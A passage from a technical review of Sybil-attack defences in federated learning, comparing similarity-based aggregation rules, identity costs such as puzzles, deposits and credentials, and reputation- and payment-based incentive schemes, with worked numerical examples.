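Krum fails when the Sybils are in the majority, while FoolsGold fails when there is only one attacker. The lone attacker's update resembles no other, so it gets a weight of 1, while the honest updates all resemble each other and get 0. Even when FoolsGold produces a good result, it discards four of the five honest participants, because each of their updates has a similarity of 0.96 to another update. The update (5, 0) is kept only because its closest match is slightly less similar.

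Two hospitals with similar patients can also both end up with a weight of zero if their histories have a similarity of 0.9 and a third participant's data is unusual. They could get their weight back by registering as one participant. In the hospital test by Tertulino and colleagues, FoolsGold held label-flipping Sybils to less than 4 per cent of the weight, but it failed to stop Sybils that sent noisy updates, because the honest hospitals' updates were more alike than the Sybils' were.

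As with the two equal groups earlier, we can't tell from the updates alone which reading is right. Each relies on an outside assumption, either that most identities are honest or that honest data is varied. Varied data may be a reasonable assumption for an open project with participants from many places, but it is doubtful when people join because they all have the same kind of data.

Most recent defences still treat similarity as a sign of honesty. The survey *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (2026) describes a common approach that compares updates with a reference update and assumes that honest ones roughly align with it. In *GShield* (2025), the server groups updates by cosine similarity and treats the largest dense cluster as honest. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) compares the updates' compression errors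 and trusts participants who are close to the majority. Its main experiments use IID data and 9 attackers among 25 participants. A large group of identical Sybils would look like the honest cluster under either of the last two methods.

### Using both readings at once

Combining FoolsGold with a robust rule, in either order, covers more attacks than using either alone, but their errors can also add up. In the toy model with one Sybil, FoolsGold leaves only the attacker's update, and no later rule can recover the honest ones. If Krum runs first and there are six Sybils, it leaves only a Sybil's update.

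Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *ProDiGy*, instead build both readings into one score. With $n$ participants and at most $f$ attackers, participant $k$ gets a proximity score $s_p$ and a dissimilarity score $s_d$:

$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{n-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}, \qquad s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma(N_k)}{\|\mu(N_k)\|}$$

Here $\delta_{k,i}$ is the squared distance from $k$'s update to its $i$-th nearest neighbour. The proximity score ignores the nearest $f-1$ neighbours, which may come from accomplices, and the farthest $f$, which may come from attackers. The set $N_k$ contains $k$'s own update and the $f-1$ nearest to it, and has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A participant surrounded by near-copies therefore gets a low dissimilarity score. The server multiplies the two scores, discards the updates with the $f$ lowest products, and averages the rest using their products as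 weights.

With two Sybils in the toy model, both get a score of zero, all five honest participants keep some weight, and the result is (4.4, 0), compared with an honest average of (3.8, 0). With one Sybil, the operator still has to set $f$ to 2, because $f = 1$ would leave each participant alone in its group and make every dissimilarity score zero. With $f = 2$, the result is (4.6, 0). The method fails against six Sybils because it requires an honest majority.

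Ergisi and colleagues tested ProDiGy on small photographs with ten participants, including three attackers. They strengthened each competing rule by first averaging every update with its nearest neighbours. The table shows final accuracy on strongly non-IID data, without momentum.

| Attack | ProDiGy | Median, trimmed mean, Krum and others |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.7% | 74.1–77.1% |
| Same small bias from every attacker | 66.1% | 10.3–23.7% |
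| Each attacker reverses its own honest update | 61.5% | 65.9–69.4% |

The large gain comes from an attack in which all three attackers send the same vector. This is an easy case for ProDiGy because their dissimilarity scores are exactly zero. When the attackers' updates differed, as in the last row, ProDiGy did worse than the other rules. With momentum, its accuracy under this attack fell to 46.7 per cent, while plain averaging reached 64.0. Ergisi and colleagues point out that in such varied data, an attacker's update can be closer to an honest one than two honest updates are to each other. They leave attacks designed to evade both scores to future work. ProDiGy keeps no history of its own, so it can't use past rounds to find the common direction of Sybils who add noise.

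### SybilWall and networks without a server

FoolsGold compares every pair of participants, so the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of participants. It also needs a server that receives updates from all of them. In *decentralised learning*, which has no server, each participant sends its model to its neighbours in a network and combines the models it receives with its own. Two Sybils could then escape detection by connecting to different honest participants, so that no honest participant receives models from both.

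*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (Werthenbach and Pouwelse, 2023) proposes SybilWall, which deals with this by spreading histories through the network. In each round, a participant sends every neighbour its own signed history and one it has received from someone else. It picks the second history at random but favours nearby sources. By default, each extra step a history has travelled makes it 55 per cent less likely to be picked. The signatures prevent Sybils from altering other participants' histories on the way.

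Each participant then applies FoolsGold's comparison to all the histories it has, but combines only the models of its direct neighbours. A participant with a single Sybil neighbour can therefore recognise that neighbour because its history resembles that of another Sybil elsewhere in the network. Each participant leaves its own model out of the comparison and always gives it full weight.

These histories are sums of whole models, because a participant can't verify which model a neighbour started from and so can't work out the neighbour's update. The sums partly reflect where a participant is in the network, so Sybils in different places could have different histories even if they train on the same data. Werthenbach and Pouwelse avoid this problem by assuming that the attacker lacks the resources to train a separate model for each Sybil. They acknowledge that a click farm could do so with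 its many devices. They also assume that every participant has at least one honest neighbour and no more than a fixed number of connections.

Werthenbach and Pouwelse tested SybilWall with 99 honest participants on four image datasets. When honest participants averaged four connections to Sybils each, most other rules failed, but SybilWall and plain FoolsGold were unaffected. With an average of one connection, SybilWall and some of the other rules prevented the label-flipping attack on clothing images. A backdoor attack still gradually succeeded, so Werthenbach and Pouwelse suggest stopping training once accuracy levels off.

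On handwritten digits, attacks on SybilWall became less successful as the attacker added connections, because honest participants had more Sybils to compare. This removes much of the benefit of having many identities, but SybilWall still doesn't stop an attacker with only one identity. Jia and colleagues' scheme, which also works without a server, uses earned reputation instead of similarity. Sybils in this scheme gain nothing by looking different from each other, but each new one starts with a reputation of 0.5.

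Werthenbach and Pouwelse also tried combining SybilWall with rules that rely on an honest majority. All three combinations stopped more attacks than SybilWall alone but made the model less accurate. Taking the median of the half of the models with the highest SybilWall scores gave the best compromise. A median weighted by those scores was about as good at stopping attacks but reduced accuracy much more. Removing the one model that Krum rated as most typical reduced accuracy only slightly but was the least effective at stopping attacks.

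## What a new identity should cost

FoolsGold and SybilWall try to recognise Sybils but don't make them harder to create. If anyone can join by generating a key pair or opening an account, an attacker can create as many identities as they like. They can also abandon an identity with a bad record and return under a new name, which is called *whitewashing*.

*The social cost of cheap pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies how free names harm a community whose members rely on each other's records. In its model, players meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two players who cooperate earn 1 each, and two who cheat earn nothing. A player who cheats a cooperator earns 2, while the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up the record behind any name. After each round, a share $\alpha$ of the players leaves and newcomers replace them.

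If names are permanent, players can keep up full cooperation by cheating only those who broke the rules in the previous round. This threat fails if new names are free, because a cheat can come back as a newcomer. Players could threaten to stop cooperating forever as soon as anyone cheats, but then a single mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

What does work is making newcomers pay dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who often cheat them in return, so nobody wants to become a newcomer again. If players stay for ten rounds on average ($\alpha = 0.1$), cheating newcomers 58 per cent of the time is enough. The average payoff per round is then about

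$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2-\alpha}$$

which is 5 per cent below full cooperation for $\alpha = 0.1$ and 0.5 per cent below it for $\alpha = 0.01$. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where players occasionally make mistakes, no other stable arrangement does noticeably better. Honest newcomers bear most of this loss because nobody can distinguish them from returning cheats.

### Newcomer weight and whitewashing

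In federated learning, a low weight for newcomers has a similar purpose to dues. With dues, an established player who cheats a newcomer gains half of what the newcomer loses, but when a server gives a useful update too little weight, the model learns less and everyone is worse off. Friedman and Resnick conclude for this reason that slow starts, in which newcomers first play for low stakes, are less efficient than dues. An operator could instead give new updates full weight and pass the newcomers' rewards to established participants. This would deter free-riders, but it would suit an attacker who only wants to damage the model.

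If participants can create new identities at will, anyone whose reputation falls below a newcomer's can rejoin under a new one. *Fast, Private, and Protected* starts everyone at the maximum reputation of 1 and uses reputation to select participants, so a new identity erases any penalty, while an honest participant that keeps its identity has to earn back the reputation it lost.

Whitewashing can also be more effective than alternating good and bad rounds. With a moving average, an alternating attacker's harmful updates get a total weight of at most 25 over 100 rounds. An attacker that takes a new identity for every harmful update gets 50 if newcomers have a starting weight of 0.5. If the starting weight is 0.05, it gets only 5, but it can make up for this by using ten identities at once.

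To find the price of influence, suppose that registering an identity costs $c$ and a round of honest work costs $h$. If $r_n$ is an identity's weight after $n$ good rounds, an attacker pays

$$\min_n \frac{c + nh}{r_n}$$

per unit of weight, where one unit is the weight of a fully established participant. The table gives this price for a moving average with $\gamma = 0.9$, measured in rounds of honest work.

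| Newcomer weight | Free registration | Registration costs ten rounds of work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0 | 30 |
| 0 | 10 | 31 |

If registration is free, an attacker can gain influence for free whenever newcomers have any weight above zero. If registration has a price, lowering the newcomer weight from 0.5 to 0.05 raises the cost of influence by half. Lowering it further to zero hardly matters, because the attacker would spend about ten rounds building up its identities' weight anyway.

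A lower starting weight reduces the influence of honest newcomers. A participant who starts at 0.5 and stays for 20 rounds loses 22 per cent of the weight they would have had if fully established from the start. A participant who starts at 0.05 loses 42 per cent. Over 200 rounds, the losses are only 2.5 and 5 per cent, so low newcomer weights do the most harm in projects where participants stay only briefly.

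The figures in the table also depend on an attacker having to do the training to get good scores. An attacker using ACE can instead forecast an update in less than half a per cent of the time training takes. If these forecasts score as well as honest updates, the figure of 10 in the bottom row falls to about 0.04.

### Probation with checked work

In *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021) make newcomers do work that others can check. Their system has no central server and trains on public data. A public random number determines which examples each participant uses, so anyone can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

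A newcomer computes gradients like everyone else, but the others don't use its gradients to update the model. It publishes a signed hash of each gradient. In every round, the system randomly picks some trusted participants to recalculate another participant's gradient. The newcomer becomes trusted after $T$ successful checks. A single wrong or missing hash gets it banned, even after it becomes trusted.

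Splitting computing power between identities doesn't pay under this rule. Suppose an attacker with one computer does the work of identity A in a share $p$ of rounds and that of identity B in the rest. The expected number of identities that pass is

$$p^T + (1-p)^T$$

For $T > 1$, this is below 1 unless the attacker puts all its work into one identity. With an even split and $T = 10$, the value is 0.002. The chance that both identities pass is about one in a million, but an attacker can keep trying, so $T$ has to be large enough that repeated attempts are also very unlikely to succeed.

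With $n$ participants and $k$ checks per round, an honest newcomer needs about $Tn/k$ rounds to pass. That is 80 rounds for 16 participants, two checks per round and $T = 10$. The checks also take up an eighth of the group's computing power throughout training.

Gorbunov and colleagues recommend a probation long enough for the model to recover from an attack before a banned attacker can return. In their tests with almost half the participants hostile, a tenth of the total training time was more than three times as long as the longest recovery. But with a probation of that length, a volunteer who joins during the last tenth of training contributes nothing.

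To stop newcomers from overwhelming the group, there can be at most half as many newcomers on probation as trusted participants. Other newcomers wait in a queue. An attacker could fill the probation places with identities that do no work, each of which would stay until its first check.

Attackers can also approve each other's work without checking it, and use the computing power they save to support more identities. The system therefore works only if attackers hold somewhat less than half of all computing power. It can't ban anyone permanently, since an attacker can always go through probation again. Doing so takes about 142 rounds if seven of the 16 participants are hostile, because only checks by honest participants reliably make the attacker do any work. Gorbunov and colleagues describe the joining rule as a heuristic, and their convergence proofs cover only a group that nobody new can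 join.

A more basic problem is that these checks need public data, and most federated learning uses private data. Nobody else can recalculate a hospital's update without its patient records, for example. The server could instead put newcomers on probation and score their updates in the usual way, but then an attacker could pass probation by submitting forecasts.

### Puzzles that get easier

A computational puzzle makes participants spend computing power whether or not anyone can check their training. *Mitigation of Sybil-based Poisoning Attacks in Permissionless Decentralized Learning* (Mosqueda González, Hasan and Brunie, 2025) proposes SyDeLP, a system that requires a solved puzzle with every update. Solving the puzzle takes many steps that must be done in order, but others can verify the solution quickly. Each puzzle depends on the participant's key, its update and the latest entry in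 a shared public record, so an attacker can't solve it early or use one solution for several identities.

SyDeLP rewards a good record with easier puzzles instead of a higher aggregation weight. A robust rule such as Multi-Krum decides which updates to average. A participant's score $\Phi$ rises by 1 when the rule keeps its update and falls by 1, but never below zero, when the rule discards it. If training lasts $T$ rounds and the first puzzle has difficulty $D$, the next puzzle has difficulty

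$$D\left(\frac{T-a}{T-1}\right)^{\Phi}$$

The operator chooses $a \ge 1$ ($\alpha$ in Mosqueda González and colleagues' notation). When puzzles get easier for old identities, an attacker can use the effort it saves to add more Sybils. If the attacker can solve $P$ puzzles of full difficulty per round, the formula limits it to $aP$ Sybils by the end of training.

Suppose training lasts 100 rounds and the robust rule can withstand 40 attackers. The next table shows how $a$ affects an honest participant whose updates the rule always keeps, and the strongest attacker the system can withstand.

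| $a$ | Final puzzle difficulty | Honest participant's total puzzle work | Attacker's limit at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 40 puzzles per round |
| 2 | 37% | 63% | 20 puzzles per round |
| 5 | 2% | 24% | 8 puzzles per round |

In practice, honest participants' puzzle work would fall by less. If the operator sets Multi-Krum to withstand 40 attackers among 100 participants, it discards 40 updates per round even when nobody is hostile. An honest participant's score then rises by only about 0.2 per round, and with $a = 2$ its total puzzle work falls by about a tenth.

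Whitewashing takes extra computation under SyDeLP because a new key starts with the hardest puzzle. A participant needs less computation if it keeps its key and alternates between honest and malicious updates. Each discarded update sets it back by one step, and it regains that step with its next accepted update.

Mosqueda González and colleagues tested SyDeLP on spam detection with 100 participants, 33 of them hostile. It withstood more kinds of attack than SybilWall and MAB-RFL, but all three defences failed almost completely when Sybils trained different models on flipped labels. These experiments mainly test Multi-Krum, because the number of Sybils was fixed. Mosqueda González and colleagues leave to future work the worst-case attack, in which Sybils accumulate as their puzzles get easier.

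The puzzle also has to be easy enough for the slowest honest participant to solve in time. An attacker with eight processors, each five times as fast as an old phone, can then solve 40 puzzles while the phone solves one. Solving puzzles also contributes nothing to the model. Friedman and Resnick make a similar complaint about time-consuming registration, and note that a fee at least goes to someone else.

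### Deposits

Participants who pay a deposit get it back unless they misbehave. A deposit therefore costs honest participants much less than a fee of the same size, as long as the server judges them correctly. Friedman and Resnick point out that someone has to decide who forfeits a deposit, whereas a fee requires no such decision.

In federated learning, the decision to keep a deposit would depend on contribution scores. Suppose each harmful update is worth \$100 to an attacker and the server detects half of them. The deposit then has to be more than \$200 to make attacks unprofitable on average. If the server also wrongly flags 5 per cent of a typical hospital's updates, the hospital loses about \$10 per round on average. A rare-disease clinic with bad scores in 40 per cent of rounds loses about \$80. The operator could wait for several bad scores before keeping a deposit, but an attacker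 could then also send several harmful updates before losing it.

A deposit is a weak deterrent if identities can earn money without being caught. *Tokenized Reward Systems for Federated Learning* (Sendros, Pavlidis and colleagues, 2026) analysed a scheme in which participants prove that their score is above a threshold without revealing it. Everyone who passes gets a reward in proportion to their stake. If all stakes are equal, ten Sybils that barely pass get a third of the money alongside 20 honest participants. If rewards were proportional to scores instead, and the Sybils scored 50 while the others scored 75, the Sybils would get a quarter.

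The threshold also became easier for noise to pass as training went on. The score was an update's cosine similarity to the combined update, which includes the update itself. Honest updates shrink as the model converges, while random noise can stay the same length and so make up more of the combined update. In a test with ten participants per round, an attacker who sent noise scored 0.12 in round 2 and 0.50 in round 10. Attackers got about 2.4 times as much of the reward under the threshold as when payment depended on scores. A server that used this check to decide on deposits would return them to participants who had done nothing.

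As long as a deposit is safe, it costs its owner only the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. The refundable \$10 stake that Onobhayedo and Oamen propose therefore does little to discourage splitting. At 5 per cent interest, the stake costs 0.14 cents per day. With one round per day, the base reward is seven times that, so the identity makes a profit once it has earned back its other registration costs.

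Several other systems use deposits. *Robust Reputation-Driven Crowdsourced Federated Learning* lets tasks require them, and Bittensor, the network behind Gauntlet, gives validators influence according to their stake. *FLAI Protocol* (2026) proposes taking the stakes of participants who appear to raise each other's scores. This might catch colluding Sybils, but it could also penalise two honest hospitals with similar patients.

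Attackers can sometimes exploit a rule for confiscating part of a deposit by splitting into several identities. *On Sybil-proofness in Restaking Networks* (2025) examines networks in which one deposit guarantees several services, and proves that one such rule withstands one type of Sybil attack but not another.

### Why a fixed price favours the rich

With puzzles and deposits, every identity costs the same, so an attacker with ten times the budget can have ten times as many. An attacker with budget $B$ can match $n$ honest participants in number unless each identity costs more than $B/n$. Against an attacker with \$1 million, a federation of ten clinics would have to charge each clinic more than \$100,000. A project with 10,000 volunteers would have to charge each volunteer more than \$100, which would still deter most of them.

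Friedman and Resnick describe the same problem with entry fees. In their example, a rich player minds losing a dollar only a hundredth as much as a poor player does, and players stay for ten rounds on average. Cheating once gains a player 1, so the fee has to be about 110 to deter rich players. But a poor player can earn at most about 10 from taking part, so won't join if the fee is that high. Any fee low enough for poor players to join is therefore too low to stop rich players from cheating and re-registering.

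In practice the difference may be even greater, because a rich attacker can also get computing power and credit more cheaply. Another disadvantage of deposits is that the attacker can withdraw the money afterwards and use it to attack another project.

### A vote with 300 Sybils

Jia and colleagues compared reputation with a puzzle and a stake in OpenCLAW-Nexus. Reputation sets the weight of updates in this system, but the Sybil test measured decisions about whether to accept a new shared model. Participants voted, and a decision counted as correct if it agreed with the model's performance on a public benchmark. Newcomers' votes had a weight of 0.5, while those of reliable members reached more than 0.85 after about 50 rounds.

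With 300 Sybils, the network reached the correct decision 84.2 per cent of the time. The figure was 62.8 per cent when votes were equal but each identity had to solve a puzzle first, and 47.6 per cent when votes depended on a fixed stake. These are single estimates without error ranges. The puzzle also took only five seconds to solve, so one processor could register all 300 Sybils in 25 minutes. Jia and colleagues describe the Sybils as 30 per cent of the network, but they also report 1,000 honest participants, which would make the share 23 per cent.

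Accepting a model takes 67 per cent of the voting weight. The table shows how many Sybils an attacker would need against 1,000 established members who each have a reputation of 0.85 and all vote correctly.

| Weight of a new identity | To match the members | To block a good model | To force through a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a member | 1,000 | 493 | 2,031 |
| 0.5 | 1,700 | 838 | 3,452 |
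| 0.05 | 17,000 | 8,374 | 34,516 |

By this calculation, 300 Sybils couldn't decide any vote on their own, even with equal weights, so some honest members must have voted wrongly too. If 15 per cent of honest members and all 300 Sybils reject a good model, it fails with 65 per cent of the vote under equal weights but passes with 72 per cent when votes are weighted by reputation.

With a newcomer weight of 0.5, an attacker needs only 70 per cent more Sybils to match the members. One processor solving the five-second puzzle would register the required 1,700 Sybils in less than two and a half hours. With a newcomer weight of 0.05, registering enough Sybils to match the members would take it about a day.

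To discourage whitewashing, OpenCLAW-Nexus makes new identities wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate aggregation or take part in votes that need a large majority. An attacker can avoid the delay by registering identities well in advance. New identities can also submit updates at half weight during the delay. At the estimated rate of voting errors, a participant whose updates are always harmful ends up with a reputation of about 0.17, so it can triple its aggregation weight by switching to a new identity.

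### Credentials

An authority that checks who participants are can limit the number of identities without charging a high price for each. Tertulino and colleagues designed such a system for hospitals. A licensing board or health ministry checks a hospital's documents and signs an expiring credential for its account. In each round, the hospital records a hash of its update on a blockchain, which accepts the entry only if the credential is valid. The server then combines only the updates that match an accepted hash.

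An attacker can still generate any number of keys but must deceive or corrupt the authority to use them. Whitewashing becomes equally difficult, because the authority can revoke a hospital's credential and refuse to issue another. The blockchain also rejects old credentials resubmitted after a revocation.

Honest hospitals have to wait for the authority to check their documents, and they give up anonymity. Using a blockchain also adds fees, which Tertulino and colleagues estimate at \$28 per round for ten hospitals on the main Ethereum network, or \$0.14 on a network built on top of it. A federation with a trusted server could avoid these fees by letting the server check the credentials.

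The system depends on the authority being honest and keeping its signing key safe. An attacker loses nothing when an attempt is rejected, so credentials don't stop anyone from flooding the system with requests. They also don't stop a licensed hospital from sending harmful updates, as Tertulino and colleagues confirmed experimentally.

Credentials suit hospitals because an authority already licenses them, there are relatively few of them, and convincing fakes are difficult to set up. Hospitals in a federation usually know who the other members are, so they lose little privacy by showing credentials. No comparable authority licenses anonymous volunteers. Checking the passports of 10,000 phone owners might cost more than their updates are worth, and some owners would rather not reveal that they take part.

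Friedman and Resnick propose a compromise: an intermediary gives each person a single pseudonym per community without learning which one it is. The person creates a new key, disguises it mathematically and sends it to the intermediary with a request signed under their real name. The intermediary checks that this person hasn't asked before and signs the disguised key. The person then removes the disguise, which leaves a valid signature on a key the intermediary has never seen. They should wait before using the key, or the intermediary could guess its owner from the timing.

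Since nobody can replace such a pseudonym, a bad record stays with its owner, and the community can trust newcomers from the start. In federated learning, newcomers could then get a much higher weight. But the intermediary would still need a reliable way to check real names, and people might sell their pseudonyms. If volunteers started with full weight and an attacker could buy pseudonyms for \$20 each, matching the weight of ten honest volunteers would cost \$200.

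## When honest contribution is the most profitable choice

Puzzles, deposits and credentials make cheating harder or more expensive. An operator can also make honest work more profitable by basing participants' rewards on their track records.

A good record can give a participant rewards, such as money or a better copy of the model, and more influence through a higher aggregation weight. A free-rider wants the rewards and doesn't care how much its update counts, while an attacker trying to insert a backdoor wants the influence and may not care about the rewards.

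Many schemes, including RFFL, use the same record to set both a participant's influence on the model and its rewards. Xu and Lyu designed RFFL's unequal rewards for competitors, such as financial firms, who wouldn't want to share the finished model equally with participants who spent less on data. But using one record for both means that a free-rider who fakes it gains influence as well as rewards, and an attacker earns rewards while building up its reputation.

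### What each choice pays in one round

Suppose the operator pays $\eta$ dollars per unit of contribution score. A participant can then choose between four options:

| Choice | Payoff in one round |
|---|---|
| Honest work | $\eta s_H - c$ |
| Free riding | $\eta s_F - c_F$ |
| Poisoning | $\eta s_P - c_P + bw$ |
| Staying out | 0 |

Here $s$ is the score that each kind of update gets and $c$ is what it costs to produce. The participant's aggregation weight is $w$, and $b$ is what a harmful update with a weight of 1 would be worth to the attacker. Honest work beats free riding if

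$$\eta\,(s_H - s_F) > c - c_F$$

and it beats staying out if $\eta s_H > c$.

If honest training costs \$1 and scores 0.9, while a free-rider's update costs nothing and scores 0.1, honest training is more profitable only when the operator pays more than \$1.25 per unit of score. If the fake update scores 0.85, the operator has to pay more than \$20 per unit. If it scores as well as honest work, as some forecast updates do, no rate of pay makes honest training more profitable.

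The left side of the condition is also zero if everyone gets the same reward, as in ordinary federated learning, where the reward is the shared model. A participant then trains only if the improvement from its own work is worth more to it than the cost of training. Huynh, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation-driven Cooperation in Lattice-based Decentralized Federated Learning through Evolutionary Game Theory*, simulated devices on a grid that exchange models with their four neighbours and tend to copy neighbours who are doing better. Rewards and penalties based on reputation raised the share of devices that cooperated from fewer than 5 per cent to almost all, and average accuracy from about 70 to 82 per cent. *Incentivizing High-quality Participation From Federated Learning Agents* (2025) also attributes free riding to paying everyone according to the accuracy of the shared model, and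 argues that it disappears when pay depends on a score for each participant's contribution.

Pay is much less effective against poisoning. If a harmful update costs as much to train as an honest one, honest work is more profitable only if $\eta(s_H - s_P) > bw$. Suppose the attacker has a weight of $w = 0.1$ and would gain $b = \$1,000$ from a harmful update with full weight, so the update is worth \$100 to them. Even if it scores zero and honest work scores 0.9, $\eta$ has to exceed \$111, and the operator would have to pay every honest participant about \$100 per round for work that costs \$1. No amount of pay deters a backdoor that scores as well as honest work.

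### When future pay is at stake

Now suppose the operator pays $\eta$ times a participant's reputation, which is a moving average of its scores from earlier rounds. Skipping the work in one round lowers the score by $d = s_H - s_F$. This lowers the reputation by $(1-\gamma)d$ in the next round, by $\gamma(1-\gamma)d$ in the one after, and so on. If the participant stays for each further round with probability $q$, and free riding costs nothing, honest work wins if

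$$\eta d\;\frac{q(1-\gamma)}{1-\gamma q} > c$$

The fraction is the part of the lost pay that falls within the participant's expected stay. It approaches 1 for someone who stays forever, which gives the one-round condition again. For the earlier example, with $c$ = \$1 and $d = 0.8$, the lowest rates of pay that make honest work worthwhile are:

| Average stay | $\gamma = 0.8$ | $\gamma = 0.9$ | $\gamma = 0.95$ |
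|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | \$1.94 | \$2.64 | \$4.03 |
| 100 rounds | \$1.31 | \$1.38 | \$1.50 |

A long memory therefore weakens the incentive for participants who don't stay long, because they leave before most of the penalty arrives. The incentive also weakens near the end of training. If $m$ paid rounds remain after the current one, the fraction becomes $1-\gamma^m$. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and pay of \$2 per unit, a participant who knows when training ends earns the most by stopping work for the last ten rounds. The operator could prevent this by also paying for the current score, or by holding back some of the pay until it has scored the final updates.

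Future pay deters poisoning a little. At \$2 per unit, an established honest participant makes a profit of \$0.80 per round, so exclusion with 100 rounds left costs it \$80, which deters only attackers who would gain less than \$80 from poisoning. The pay also makes a build-up attack cheaper. Without pay, an attacker who needs 20 good rounds to build a reputation would bear the cost of that work, but any scheme that makes honest work profitable covers the cost and adds a profit.

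### An equilibrium with many strategic participants

In *A Reputation-Aware Defense Framework for Strategic Behaviors in Federated Learning* (*Telecom*, 2025), Cai, Xu and colleagues claim to prove that honest participation is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no participant can gain by being dishonest if all the others are honest. They also report experiments in which up to 60 per cent of participants were strategic.

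In their scheme, the server scores each participant on the cosine $\alpha$ between its update and the combined update, on how often it takes part, and on how steady the length of its updates is. A moving average of these scores is the reputation $r$. The aggregation weight is proportional to $r$ times dataset size, and the reward is $\eta r\alpha$. If $\varepsilon$ is the cost that a participant saves by sending a low-effort update, and $\Delta_r$ is the resulting difference in reputation, their condition for honesty is

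$$\eta > \frac{\varepsilon}{\Delta_r\,\alpha}$$

(The printed payoff for cheating subtracts the saved cost instead of adding it, but the condition itself has the right form.)

The proof is a short sketch and doesn't derive $\Delta_r$ from the rule for updating reputations. In the experiments, honest participants kept a reputation above 0.85, while lazy ones fell below 0.3. With a gap of 0.55 and a cosine of 0.9, $\eta$ has to be about twice the saved cost. But with Cai and colleagues' $\gamma$ of 0.9, one lazy round opens a gap of only about 0.055, so $\eta$ would have to be about twenty times the saved cost if only that round counted. Losses in later rounds make up the difference only if the participant stays. They claim that honesty is best in every round of a game with a fixed number of rounds, but the proof doesn't show why a participant should work in the last one.

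The condition also assumes that honest work earns a noticeably better reputation. This assumption fails when a participant submits a good forecast of the combined update instead of doing the work, because $\Delta_r$ is then close to zero. It may also fail when most participants are lazy in the same way, because the combined update then resembles theirs.

The proof doesn't cover one party with many identities, because Cai and colleagues model a game between the server and a single participant who can only train fully or send a low-effort update. Suppose training costs \$1 and $\eta$ is \$2. With a reputation of 0.85 and a cosine of 0.9, one identity earns \$1.53 per round, a profit of \$0.53. A party that trains once and submits the same update under five such identities makes a profit of \$6.65. The scheme looks for clusters of similar updates but penalises only those that deviate from the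 general trend, so copies of a good update go unpenalised.

This limitation is common. *SettleFL* (2026), a system for paying participants through a blockchain, proves its equilibrium by assuming that everyone else stays honest when one participant deviates. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (2025) mentions some earlier analyses of incentives that do account for collusion and Sybil attacks.

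Cai and colleagues exclude Byzantine attacks such as mislabelled data and random noise, so their figure of 60 per cent does not show that the scheme exceeds the honest-majority limit of robust aggregation rules. Their strategic participants do a fifth of the training, skip half the rounds, become lazy after the first 30 per cent of rounds, or coordinate lazy updates in groups of three to five. Such updates are weak but mostly point in a useful direction. With the reported reputations and equal datasets, if 60 per cent of participants were lazy, they would still hold about 35 per cent of the weight, which could be disastrous if their updates were harmful.

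On small photographs, the scheme reached 77.1 per cent accuracy when 60 per cent of participants were strategic, compared with 70.2 per cent for an older trust-based method. When 40 per cent were strategic, Cai and colleagues report 68.4 per cent for plain averaging and again 77.1 per cent for their scheme, so one of the two 77.1 figures may be a mistake. The reputations are also puzzling, because no score can exceed 0.8 under the printed formulas and default settings. Cai and colleagues presumably rescaled the measures in their experiments.

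The test of collusion was mild because the server picked only 10 of 100 participants at random each round, so a colluding group of five had on average 0.5 members taking part. Cai and colleagues report that clustering found 85 per cent of the colluding groups. However, accuracy fell by 2.3 per cent when they gave the cosine more influence over reputation, because colluders imitated the combined update.

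### Paying for agreement

*Peer prediction* pays participants when their reports agree more often than they would by chance, so the server needs no correct answers to compare them with. Witt, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning*, apply this to model updates with a rule called KFCA. In the version that needs no public data, the server reduces each update to a list of signs that show whether each parameter should go up or down. It then compares two participants:

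1. It picks a parameter and pays 1 if their signs for it match.
2. It picks one other parameter for each participant, and subtracts 1 if the signs for these two unrelated parameters match.
3. It repeats this for many parameters and several partners, and averages the results.

The subtraction removes credit for matching by chance. Two participants who always report a plus match in both steps and earn nothing.

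Suppose half the parameters should go up and half down, and each trained participant gets 80 per cent of the signs right. Two of them agree on the same parameter 68 per cent of the time and on unrelated parameters 50 per cent of the time, so the expected payment is 0.68 − 0.50 = 0.18. Random signs earn 0, and an update with every sign reversed earns −0.18. If training costs \$1, the operator has to pay more than \$5.56 per unit to make training worthwhile.

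An older rule, Correlated Agreement, first uses everyone's reports to estimate which answers tend to occur together, then pays for those combinations. If one participant always reverses its signs, the server finds that this participant's minus goes with everyone else's plus, and pays for that combination. In a test with five participants, one that reversed its signs still got full pay under Correlated Agreement while the model got worse, but got less under KFCA.

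Witt and colleagues prove that honest reporting earns the most under KFCA if matching reports are positively correlated and different ones negatively correlated. With two possible answers, this requires each participant to be right more than half the time and to make errors independently of the others. The exception is that everyone could swap the labels in the same way and earn just as much. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) notes that the rule on which KFCA builds has a dishonest equilibrium that pays as much as the truth. If a share $\lambda$ of participants reverse their signs and honest ones have an error rate of $e$, an honest participant earns

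$$(1-2\lambda)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - 2e(1-e)\right)$$

which is positive as long as fewer than half are hostile.

However, the proof assumes that each participant's report depends only on what that participant has observed. Identities controlled by one party can violate this assumption by agreeing on a report beforehand. In the next table, one party controls five identities alongside ten honest participants, and the server compares each identity with the other 14.

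| What the five identities send | Each of the five earns | Each honest participant earns |
|---|---|---|
| Five separately trained updates | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| One trained update, copied | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| One list of random signs, copied | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| Five different lists of random signs | 0 | 0.12 |

Copies always match each other, so each pair earns 0.5. A party that trains once and copies the result earns 1.36 in total, more than seven times as much as an honest participant. Even submitting random signs earns more than honest work once accomplices make up more than about 26 per cent of the identities that the server compares each Sybil with. The honest majority in the theorem doesn't prevent this.

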